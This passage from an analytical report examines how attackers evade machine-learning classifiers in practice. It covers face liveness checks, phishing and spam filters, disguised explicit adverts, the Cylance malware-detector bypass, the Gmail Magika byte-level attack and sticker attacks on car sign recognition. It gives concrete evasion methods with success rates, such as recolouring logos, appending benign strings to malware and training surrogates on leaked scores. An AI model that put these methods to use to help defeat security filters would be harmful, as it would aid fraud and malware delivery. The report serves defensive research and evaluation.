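| iProov test | Exercise | A live performer wearing a target's face | Liveness check and camera feed |
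| Wenzhou clock-ins | Accusation | A paper mask of a colleague | Liveness check, if there was one |
| Hong Kong wages | Guilty pleas | Not clear | Possibly the system's operator |

In these cases, models erred in the liveness check, which is meant to establish that the person is present. None of the cases contains evidence that the face match confused two different people. Even when someone who was not there was approved, as in Shanghai and Wenzhou, the face match had compared two pictures of the same person.

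Much research on adversarial examples against face recognition tries to make a matching model mistake one person for another. Criminals have little need to do this, because they can buy the right person's photograph for a few dollars. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at the Chinese AI security company RealAI, said in 2021 that most attacks in practice presented fakes to the liveness check, although adversarial examples were a growing threat. The claim about a growing threat calls for some caution because RealAI sells AI security. One reason to take it seriously is that the company's researchers had unlocked phones with specially computed glasses.

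### Defences for each weak point

Measuring depth is the most direct defence against masks and photographs, since a sheet of paper is flat. Zhang recommended that phone makers support three-dimensional face recognition for this reason. Depth sensing will not stop a well-made solid mask, but it makes an attack cost much more than a printout. In an office, a supervisor near the terminal would work just as well.

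Depth sensing doesn't help if the attacker replaces the whole feed, so providers need some assurance that the pictures came from the phone's camera. Cao Liang, a security specialist at the Chinese network company H3C, proposed that manufacturers add a security module to stop other software from bypassing the camera. Zhang advised providers to refuse connections from phone emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. FinCEN notes that some identity checks can flag webcam plug-ins that play recorded video. The iProov test suggests that a simple search for signs of a modified phone is not enough.

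Buyers can also ask what a supplier has tested. A product that reliably rejects masks may still accept injected video if its testers only held objects up to a camera. Mitchell reports that a recent European standard, CEN 18099, sets out test procedures for injection. iProov recommends that buyers insist on such tests. It stands to gain from this advice, but mask tests don't show whether a product can detect injected video.

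Unpredictable prompts stop only some of these attacks. The Shanghai videos worked because the checks usually asked for nodding and blinking. A request to read out a random number would have caught them, but a live face swap can get past that too. FinCEN still recommends live checks, partly because a deepfake may show inconsistencies when it has to respond, and partly because an applicant's behavior can be a warning sign. Some applicants claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another channel.

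Stricter checks also turn away honest people. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply, 100 of them impostors, and a liveness check stops 95% of the impostors and 2% of everyone else. It stops 95 impostors and 1,998 honest applicants, about 21 for every impostor stopped. The imbalance arises wherever impostors are rare. It explains Maor's remark that face checks probably overlook small glitches in a video, because a slow internet connection can produce the same glitches.

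Detecting forged documents requires different measures. FinCEN suggests, among other things, comparing the customer's documents with one another, examining an image's metadata, and searching the web for the photograph, which sometimes turns up in an online gallery of generated faces. For a licence like those in the ID.me case, the best test would be to compare the photograph with the issuing state's copy, if the provider has access to it, because even a perfect forgery doesn't change the state's record.

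Risk rules do not depend on how good a fake looks. Phone numbers, postal addresses and payment patterns would have linked Jaklitsch's claims even if every licence had been flawless. FinCEN advises banks to keep checking after an account opens, looking for logins from unexpected places, groups of accounts that act together, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives.

The repeated face was the most obvious link in the ID.me case, but searching for repeats can produce many false alarms because the provider has to compare each new applicant with everyone already on file. The expected number of false alarms is the number of comparisons multiplied by the error rate of each. With 10 million faces on file and one false match per million comparisons, an honest applicant would falsely match 10 people on average. The provider can raise the match threshold, which would miss some repeats, or investigate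 only when a matching face comes with a shared phone number or address.

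## Attacks seen in the logs of spam, phishing and abuse filters

The frauds in the previous section came to light because someone lost money and investigators traced the money. Many people try to get past filters for spam, phishing and banned content every day, and operators can instead search their logs and count the tricks used. Researchers can also collect the same material from the open web. These counts include attackers who were never charged, but they tend to miss anyone whose input passed as harmless and was never reviewed.

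### One month in a phishing detector

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank, shop or other service to collect passwords. It has to look right to the victim, so some detectors examine a screenshot of the page. A typical warning sign is a well-known company's logo on a page whose web address does not belong to that company.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied the July 2022 logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector combined several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognising a logo, comparing the page with others or finding the password form. It blocked or allowed each page based on the classifiers' combined score, and sent pages with an uncertain score to human analysts.

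The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. These concerned the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers reviewed the screenshots until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, which was 2.2% of the roughly 4,600 they had looked at. The other 98% differed from anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

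| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking mainly interfere with software that reads text in pictures, while a person can still make out the name. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and spammers similarly added noise to image spam in the 2000s.

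### Why 100 pages do not give a success rate

The sample can't show how often evasion succeeds, because it contains neither the number of evasive pages that got through nor the number that attackers tried. Pages that completely fooled the detector would have received a confident "legitimate" score, and clumsy attempts a confident phishing score, so neither would have reached the uncertain pile. If the half of the pile that the researchers didn't read resembled the half they did, the whole pile held about 200 evasive pages, or at most about 0.1% of the month's inputs. This estimate covers only borderline cases, and the number of evasive pages outside them could be much larger.

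This selection matters most for the attacks that academic papers study. Biggio and colleagues designed their attack on PDF detectors to push the score well past the threshold. If a phisher had done the same here, the page would have received a confident score and so fallen outside the sample. A reviewer looking at screenshots could also miss a change too small to see.

It is unclear whether the system finally caught the 100 pages. MITRE ATLAS reports that other components of the system did, but the published case study does not mention this. It describes pages on which the system as a whole was uncertain, and it concludes that attackers evade such detectors "with some degree of success". The two accounts could both be true, because one component can flag a page while the overall score remains uncertain. MITRE names Norton Research Group as the source of its entry, and two of the study's authors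 worked there, so the entry may draw on unpublished details. Without the final verdicts, the case is good evidence of what phishers tried but tells us little about how well it worked.

### How spam meets Facebook's four layers

A log from a content classifier covers only the inputs that reached it. At Facebook, most abuse is supposed to fail earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company Meta, explain the system with a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image and a link. The attempt has to pass the four layers outlined earlier, which look for the following:

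1. **Automation.** The check for bots and scripts also looks for phone emulators. It covers reading as well as posting, and it applies even to visitors who have not logged in.
2. **Access.** Besides stolen access tokens, this layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and sham advertisers.
3. **Activity.** The comparison with normal users covers whom the account contacts and what mix of actions it takes, as well as its speed.
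4. **Application.** The content classifiers look for things such as nudity, hate speech or gun sales. If the other layers work, most violations that get this far come from ordinary users and are small in scale.

The activity layer works because spammers must reach many strangers quickly to make money, and ordinary users do not behave this way. A single post earns very little, since hardly anyone who sees an advert for counterfeit sunglasses buys a pair. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal user would be hard to catch, but would give up the volume that makes spam profitable. Facebook can accept missing a few such spammers, and the content classifiers may still stop them.

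A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer acted, partly because the layers influence one another. If an account looks somewhat suspicious, the system may let it through but lower the number of posts it can make. The spammer then hits a posting limit that resulted from doubts about the account. A separate step then chooses the response, so the penalty does not reveal which layer flagged the activity either.

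Suppose a spammer blurs an image to get it past a filter, but the platform still removes the post. The blur may have been too weak, the account may have looked fake, or the spammer may have posted too fast. Each explanation calls for a different change, and testing them uses up accounts.

This account describes the system's design, which explains why a perfectly disguised image may not be enough to evade it. It gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops, so it doesn't show how often disguises work.

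### Disguised adverts on Chinese social media

Some disguises do work on other sites. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images from 76,752 popular posts on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo, which both ban explicit images. They looked for pornographic images that carried adverts and had been altered to get past filters. Most of the adverts were for sexual products, and some were for gambling or drugs.

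These adverts have to contain contact details, so the search tool first looked for text or a QR code. They also have to leave enough visible to attract customers, so the tool located each person in the picture and examined that region separately, which removed much of the disguise. Finally, it ran the whole image through four content detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the image if at least one detector failed to flag it. In a test on 500 images, half of them disguised adverts, the tool found 85% of the adverts, and 91% of the images it flagged were disguised adverts.

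The search found 4,353 disguised adverts, about 0.1% of the images checked in popular posts (0.42% on Weibo and 0.09% on Tieba). The share of illicit advertising that used a disguise remains unknown. The count excludes explicit adverts that all four detectors recognised and any adverts that the sites had already removed.

| Alteration | Share of disguised adverts |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
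| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Advertisers often combined methods, and 816 images used at least three. No detector caught more than 40% of the images, and 35.6% escaped all four. These figures understate the detectors' performance on explicit images in general, because the researchers kept only images that at least one detector missed.

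An experiment with ordinary explicit images helps explain why the tricks work. Yuan and colleagues altered 250 of them in five ways, at four settings each, and ran the results through the Google and Yahoo detectors. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, while rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. A green tint hid pictures better than a red one, probably because the detectors rely partly on skin colour. Anyone with a photo editor and a few test images could discover both weaknesses.

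The advertisers also disguised their text, using coded keywords in more than 200 images. Some replaced the name of the messaging app QQ with the Chinese word for "penguin", after the app's logo. Others wrote WeChat as the letter "v" followed by a heart emoji, which together sound like the app's Chinese name. A common open-source reader could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes (42%), although they still worked in WeChat. The researchers had selected all these images as disguised adverts, so the examples do not show how common coded spelling is on social media generally. Similarly, Cisco Talos calls hidden text in malicious emails widespread, but that does not establish what share of spam uses it.

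Accounts whose image adverts got past a content detector could still be banned. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 (89%) of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such adverts, while 399 of 472 accounts on Weibo were still active. Baidu may have acted on user complaints, posting patterns or something else, but the difference shows how much an advertiser's success depends on the rest of the system. The largest campaign ran for three months and used 1,314 accounts to spread 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture.

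### Phishing pages that research detectors missed

The largest field study of phishing pages used detectors from research papers, so it is weaker evidence about complete products but can describe each failure in detail. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that companies had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry group, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of the pages. They grouped these by appearance, discarded error pages and kept at most 1,000 from each group, which left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. The cap gives rare designs more weight than they had in real phishing traffic.

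Phishpedia, a detector that compares logos with a reference list, caught 70% of the phishing pages overall and 88% of those imitating brands on its list. The second figure fell to 74% when the list lacked recent versions of the logos, so ordinary rebranding lowered detection by more than 13 percentage points. The uncertain pages in the commercial detector's log support the same conclusion. Phishpedia also flagged 16% of legitimate pages, too many for a product that blocks pages automatically. PhishIntention, a related detector that also looks for a login form, flagged none of the 2,500 legitimate pages but caught only 53% of the phishing pages.

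Ji and colleagues then examined by hand 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. Among Phishpedia's misses, 26% had a logo that looked much like the real one, 19% used an outdated logo, 16% had a changed background behind the logo, 9% had no logo and 6% had a logo in different colours. The researchers count all of these as evasion strategies, but some may be accidental, since someone who copies an old version of a login page may never have thought about detectors.

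These percentages also do not measure the share of phishing that uses evasion, because they exclude pages with altered logos that Phishpedia caught. A deliberately altered logo can look identical to a carelessly copied one, so even someone who counted every altered logo would have to guess which changes were deliberate.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In "Real attackers don't compute gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues say only that attackers are unlikely to use gradients. In a 2023 presentation, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The study's title has nonetheless become a slogan for the view that criminals do not use the mathematical attacks in research papers.

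A phisher who blurs a logo by moving a slider could produce the same file as one who runs a program to calculate the most effective blur. Researchers would have to ask the attacker to be certain which method they used, although forensic methods may eventually help. Apruzzese and colleagues have released the 100 screenshots for others to examine.

The study of Chinese adverts is a stronger test because Yuan and colleagues searched specifically for signs of gradient methods. They looked for clear images with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check whether their search tool could find such images, they used a standard gradient method to make 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model. The model missed all 200, and the tool caught 196. If the search would have caught every such image, finding none among 4,353 suggests a true share below about 0.07%.

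That bound applies only to nearly invisible changes on two Chinese sites in 2018. If an advertiser had computed a visible pattern of noise, the table above would list the image under "added noise", the most common alteration. Random noise is a much simpler explanation for those images, but nobody checked each pattern.

Ji and colleagues present the main evidence on the other side, from pages that the phishing detector Phishpedia missed. In 206 of the misses, Phishpedia had found the right part of the page and the logo looked similar to the genuine one, but the similarity score was below the required 0.83. Of these logos, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. One Facebook logo had changes in areas that may affect the detector but that people would hardly notice. The researchers suggest that attackers might be learning to stay just under the threshold.

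This is weak evidence, because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and 0.6 to 0.83 is a wide range. A compressed or redrawn logo could easily score in that range. All 206 logos also scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical pictures score 1, so they were not the almost perfect copies that gradient methods usually aim for. However, the researchers had to guess which genuine logo each phisher had started from.

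Laboratory tests suggest why a phisher would not bother with gradient-based attacks. The researchers altered the logos on the pages of 110 brands, paired the pages with lookalike web addresses such as "faceb00k", and measured how many the detector Phishpedia still caught.

| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia caught |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Three standard gradient attacks | 58% to 61% |
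| Different font | 35% |
| Blurring | 32% |
| Different colours | 18% |
| Logo removed | 11% |

Changing the colours takes a minute and worked far better than any of the three algorithms. A gradient attack might do better if it were allowed a larger change, and some victims will distrust a page without a logo.

Phishers also lack the feedback that many such algorithms need. To test a page against the commercial detector in the July 2022 study, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist, at the risk of losing a working page each time.

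In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature a defender could use to block them all. The Tieba campaign, with its 1,238 variants of one picture, fits this description. Someone may well have used a script to make the variants, but adding random noise or rotating a picture does not require computing a gradient.

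Where researchers have looked, most attackers used simple, visible changes, and they had good reasons to. This evidence does not show that no real attacker computes gradients, and a skilled attacker with a valuable target would be the least likely to appear in these samples.

### What cheap generative tools have changed

All of the phishing pages in the July 2022 log, and most of those that Ji and colleagues collected, predate widely available language models that can write a convincing web page. Such models could help attackers produce more variants, better wording or both.

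*PhishGen* (2026) reports a laboratory test of how well language models build phishing websites. The text matched the imitated brand on 84.4% of the working pages, but the logo matched on only 18.2%. Phishpedia, a detector that compares logos, flagged just 15.5% of the pages, mostly because they had no recognisable logo. When GPT 4.1 imitated Facebook, it reproduced the logo on 84.6% of its pages, and Phishpedia flagged 87.5% of them. The low detection rate is therefore largely an unintended result of the models' failure to reproduce logos. This kind of evasion requires no knowledge of the detector. A model that copies logos well makes more convincing pages, but a logo detector is also more likely to catch them.

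Criminals use phishing pages without logos. *TraceScope* (2026) describes generic "security update" pages with no company branding, including one in Korean that asked for an email address and password and warned of a restricted account. Older visual detectors caught roughly 0% to 12% of such pages. The TraceScope system caught 56% by also considering other evidence, such as urgent wording next to a login form and a script loaded from a suspicious address. A missing logo doesn't indicate that a language model built the page, since 13 of the 100 evasive pages already had no logo in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

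The evidence from email also points to limited change so far. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails from the APWG's collection with emails that language models wrote from the target's social media posts. Language-model judges rated 75% to 92% of the generated emails as personalised, but only 8.6% of the real ones that they had classed as targeted. They rated the language as natural in about half of the real emails and nearly all of the generated ones. If most phishers were already making full use of such tools, the real emails should look more like the generated ones.

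This comparison has two limitations. Some of the real emails from 2023 onward may be partly machine-written, and averaging over several years could hide a recent increase. Personal details serve mainly to persuade the reader, and the ratings do not measure whether they help an email get past a filter.

Other attackers get around content filters by putting their material on sites with good reputations. *TraceScope* found scams on Google Forms, where a filter that checks the web address sees a trusted Google domain. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a review of research on illicit online promotion, lists similar methods, including code injected into university websites, spam pages on reputable cloud platforms and manipulated wiki entries. Generative tools can supply the text for such pages, but the pages get past reputation filters because of where they are hosted.

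Generative tools therefore seem most likely to have affected the number and fluency of attacks, while the ways of getting past filters have stayed much the same. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies sorts the tactics in one filter's logs the same way over several years.

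## Tests by researchers on products in service

Researchers who attack a product themselves know every input they sent, so they can measure what share got past a particular version of the product. A filter's logs can't show that share.

If testers get 85 of 100 malware files past an antivirus program, the 85% success rate applies only to the files they picked, the version they tested and the effort they put in. It also doesn't show whether any criminal would use the trick, so Raff and colleagues asked whether anyone would have a reason to repeat each well-known test. For some tests, they could not tell who would want to. Others exposed a weakness that a criminal could clearly use, though nobody had confirmed such use. Two tests from 2019, on a malware detector and a mail filter, belong to this more serious group.

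### A malware detector that anyone could download

Older antivirus programs compare files with signatures of known malware. Cylance PROTECT, a BlackBerry product, relied mainly on a neural network that classified files by their features, such as the pieces of text inside them. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber wanted to see whether a product that depended heavily on AI could withstand a determined attacker. They picked Cylance partly because it was easy to download, as Ashkenazy explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They had also tried to get a product from CrowdStrike, a competitor, but that was harder.

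Because the two researchers had the detector on their own computer, they could study how it extracted features and how changing a file affected its score. They found that it rated files associated with a certain video game as safer. When they added text from the game to the end of a malware file, the detector usually classified the file as harmless, so an attacker would not have to rewrite the malicious code. This is the spammers' "good word" trick applied to programs. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post announcing it took about a week.

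Sources disagree about the success rate. SearchSecurity quotes the testers as claiming success with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and "close to 90%" of a larger set of 384 files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts the rate for the 384 files at over 83%. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes information about software flaws, puts it at about 85%. Cylance's own tests produced a rate of 50%.

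The difference between 50% and 90% matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who has the product can test each modified file privately and send only those that pass. A detector that misses half of the modified files therefore gives almost no protection against that attacker, although it still stops people who don't know the trick.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019, withholding some details. It didn't give Cylance time to prepare a fix because it considered this a bypass, not a software vulnerability. Cylance objected to the description "universal", saying the trick worked against one component in certain circumstances, and issued a patch within three days. The patch checked for manipulated features, kept any one kind of feature from dominating the score, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

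The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the strings that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. It expected the underlying weakness to persist, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It recommended that companies also check files elsewhere, such as in a mail server or web proxy. Ashkenazy and Zini recommended combining machine learning with older methods such as signatures.

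### Copies trained on what a product gives away

The Cylance testers had the detector itself, whereas Proofpoint's mail filter runs on the provider's side. But the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the public record of the flaw, researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter's model on them, and studied the copy to learn which contents earned good scores. They then used what they learned to get emails past the live system, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

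This was a transfer attack on a target that revealed an unusual amount of information. It returned a score for every email instead of a yes or no, which made each email a more useful training example for the copy, even if its score was nowhere near the threshold.

Neither record gives the number of emails the researchers needed or the share of test messages that got through. The test is good evidence that leaked scores can help an attacker, but it has no success rate to compare with the others. The official severity rating was low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) pointed out that customers commonly use the spam engine with a separate scoring service. Raff and colleagues also thought the overall risk was low, because the researchers had left several other parts of the filter untouched.

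In 2021, Kaspersky's machine-learning team tested one of the company's own malware detectors, a case that MITRE's ATLAS register lists among its exercises. The product extracted a file's features on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. The team assumed an attacker who knew the features but could not see the model. It trained a substitute model on those features and altered malware to evade it. Most of the altered files also evaded Kaspersky's real model.

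Keeping the model on a server protected it less than one might expect, because the user still controlled half of the pipeline. A company that tests its own systems has little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses, although it may want to advertise its expertise.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's file sorter

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail avoids running every malware scanner on every attachment, which would be too slow and expensive. Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a model called Magika and some simpler checks identify the file's type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the PDF may go to a scanner built for a different kind of malware. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF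 scanner, which would be harder than fooling Magika.

Google had published Magika, including its weights, and Gmail was using the same version. The researchers, from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, could therefore run a white-box attack on a working product. They had permission from the Gmail team and sent malware only to their own accounts.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. A byte is roughly one character of text. Many file formats contain bytes, such as those in comments, that can be changed without affecting how the file works. The researchers used the gradient to find which of these bytes most influenced Magika's answer, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated the search.

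| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files given the wrong type |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's weights, and no need to keep the file working | 5 | 90% |
| Gmail's weights, but the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute for a retrained, private version | 10 | 35% |
| Many substitutes for the version with the new defence | 50 | 20% |

The percentages measure how often Magika misidentified a file, not how often malware reached an inbox. Getting a file past all of Gmail's checks took more work, and the researchers demonstrated it with a single PDF. They started with a malicious file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They altered it so that both Magika and the older file-type checks would misidentify it, and removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The message arrived, and the file still opened correctly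 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the ending first.

Nasr and colleagues tried several defences before they found one they considered good enough. Retraining the model and keeping the new weights private lowered the attack's success rate to the 35% in the table, but an attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them could reverse most of that drop. Training the model on attacked files, the usual way to make a model robust, reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% if it had to withstand ten changed bytes, and to below 90% for 15. Even the smaller loss would affect millions of people at Gmail's scale.

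The defence Google adopted scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key, and trains the private model on scrambled input. Changing one byte then alters the model's input in a way that an outsider can't predict, so changes that make the public model misclassify a file seldom work on the private one. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to identify file types, while more rounds make it much less accurate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

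The before-and-after comparison combines two effects, because the attacker also lost access to the deployed weights. The researchers acknowledge that the number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of effort. In most common binary formats, an attacker can freely alter over 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes, and nobody looks at them, so changing 50 is hardly harder than changing 13. Even random changes can mislead the defended model if there are enough of them. The defense does stop someone who studies the public version from getting a ready-made attack on Gmail. A person who obtained the key, or who could query the real model many times, would still have a good chance of evading it.

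### A contest with four perfect scores

Unlike the product tests, a 2021 phishing contest had several teams attack the same targets under the same rules. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter each page's code so that it got past seven machine-learning detectors but still looked the same. Each detector returned a probability that a submitted page was phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Contestants could submit as often as they liked between 6 August and 17 September, and a leader board showed everyone's successes and query counts.

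Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages. Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the organisers' data, report that the teams used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The contest broke ties by fewest queries, so the team that used 320 won. Research papers often compare attacks by query count too, and by that measure the winning attack was about 31 times as efficient as the one in fourth place.

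Ranking the contestants by working time would probably give a different order. The third-placed contestant, working alone, made a first submission on day 5 and had a perfect score on day 12. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, made their last submission on day 42. Their method relied on detailed knowledge of how browsers and web pages work. The fourth team apparently automated its queries, so most of the 9,982 probably took no human effort.

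Counting every day for every person gives 84 person-days for the winners, seven times the 12 for the person in third place. This comparison is also rough, because the winners took a "wait-and-see" approach and watched the leader board, so they did not work for 42 full days. The 84 person-days are an upper limit on their effort.

The scoring rule also shaped how the teams worked. The winners had planned to copy the detectors' models, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. Because the contest penalized queries, they used fewer and spent more of their own time. An attacker with free, unlimited queries would do better to let a program run overnight. Working by hand with few queries would make more sense if each query risked a ban or exposed a phishing page that took a day to build. A query count is therefore a poor measure of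 an attack's difficulty unless one also knows what the attacker risks with each query and how much of the other work is done by hand.

The conditions favored the attackers, who got a precise score for every attempt and faced no penalty for failure. A spammer on Facebook, by contrast, may not learn which of several layers blocked a post. The four perfect scores show that skilled people could defeat these seven detectors under such conditions, but not how they would have done against a product that hides its score.

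### Altered road signs and four commercial cars

Since 2017, researchers have been designing stickers and posters that make image models overlook a traffic sign. Most tested them only on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of the best-known designs on four recent car models from leading brands in the US. Each car used a camera to recognise signs and displayed them to the driver. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they developed the stickers on public image models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

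They drove each car past a STOP sign, a 25 mph speed limit sign or both, depending on which signs it could recognise. They ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Without stickers, every car recognised its signs every time. The three designs, two public models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 versions of the attack, and they ran each version three times.

| Sticker design | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Successful runs on commercial cars |
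|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%, compared with 6.7% overall on the cars. The design with the best published result failed in all 30 runs, although it had fooled one unnamed commercial car in its original paper. Poor copies of the stickers are unlikely to explain the gap, because the remade designs did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to create them.

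Two of the six stickers hid the STOP sign from one car in all three runs, while three other cars resisted everything. The 6.7% average therefore overstates the risk for those three cars and understates it for the vulnerable one. An attacker who could rent the vulnerable car would try all six stickers and use one that worked. Wang and colleagues told its manufacturer, but they don't name the model because of an agreement with the companies.

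The researchers also found that three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, which helps to explain the failures. When they held up a sign, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, the car still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work throughout the approach. If the camera has ten independent chances to recognise the sign and the sticker defeats each one 90% of the time, the sign stays hidden in only about 35% of approaches (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

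Research papers usually report an attack's average success rate as the car approaches a sign. Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with a measure that accounts for the car remembering a sign once it has recognized it. Some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the whole model. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because a single mistaken recognition is enough. The tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide signs, so they don't show whether the cars would resist false ones.

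Memory can't be the whole explanation, because none of the six stickers fooled the one car without it, and the car that was fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models and the public models probably matter at least as much.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked 63% of the time would fail all three about 5% of the time, so some of the 28 failed versions may work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They added up all sales of five brands to get this figure, though they tested one model each from four of them. An attack counted as a success if the display failed to show the sign, and none of the tests measured whether a car or driver would have run through it.

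### Why laboratory rates drop

The car tests fit a pattern from laboratory work on attackers with incomplete knowledge. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) noted in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that most transfer experiments give the attacker the victim's training data. This is an odd assumption, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. The researchers trained pairs of image models of the same type, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and varied how many training images and categories the two shared. The attacker could not query the victim's model and had only one attempt.

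Raff and colleagues summarise the outcome as a success rate of 33% or lower for such a grey-box attacker, compared with 100% for one who knows everything. This is roughly right, but Richards and colleagues report 35% for one combination, in which the models shared half of the categories and three quarters of the images. They also define success as the number of percentage points by which the attack lowers the victim's accuracy. A model that was right 60% of the time before the attack can't lose more than 60 points, so the 33% and 100% figures are not quite comparable. A maximum of about a third is a fair description of these experiments on small image collections, but it is not a general limit. In the Gmail study, attackers with enough substitute models did far better against a version that had only been retrained.

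For a real attacker, the unpredictability may be a bigger problem than the low average success rate. On one collection of images, the attack worked better when the two models shared fewer categories, the opposite of what one would expect. Results also varied most between repeated runs when the overlap was small. An attacker with only one chance, and a victim who will react to a failed attempt, could not tell beforehand whether the run would go well. Richards and colleagues partly solve this with a modified attack that ignores some categories at random and lets the attacker estimate a minimum success rate more reliably.

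When the two models shared few categories, training both on adversarial examples lowered the victim's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points, although it should have made the victim more robust. The training had apparently prepared the victim for attacks built on its own categories but few others.

Ordinary processing can also ruin an attack before it reaches the model. Websites routinely compress uploaded pictures, which removes the kind of fine detail that small adversarial changes consist of. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?*) used four query-based methods to alter pictures of cats so that a model classified them as dogs, then saved the pictures as JPEG files. Between 1.3% and 18.7% of the pictures kept practically all of their effect, depending on the method. The test was strict, because a picture counted as a failure if the model's confidence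 that it showed a dog fell more than slightly, even if the model might still have classified it as a dog. The two methods that held up best made coarser changes. The one with the highest rate was the researchers' own, designed with compression in mind, so an attacker who expects compression can partly allow for it.

### What the successful testers had

In the tests that succeeded, the testers had at least one of three advantages: informative feedback on each attempt, unlimited attempts, or a copy of the model. One can make up for the lack of another. The phishing contestants had no copy of the model but received an exact score for every attempt. The Gmail researchers had the actual weights, so they could do nearly all of their work without using Gmail. Skylight had all three advantages because the product ran on Skylight's own computer.

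The car researchers used stickers designed in advance on other models and did not adjust them after a failure. Their 6.7% success rate therefore applies to ready-made attacks, and someone with the car and time to adjust the stickers could probably do better. The low rate is good evidence that a published attack won't work on most cars without changes.

Researchers disagree about whether criminals ever have such advantages. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that many papers assume the attacker has access that no outsider would have. Their main example is a published attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open one patient's file unnoticed and makes other, innocent-looking requests as cover. The attack assumes that this person knows the detection model completely.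 But hospital staff would normally have no contact with that model, and asking the IT department for access would look suspicious.

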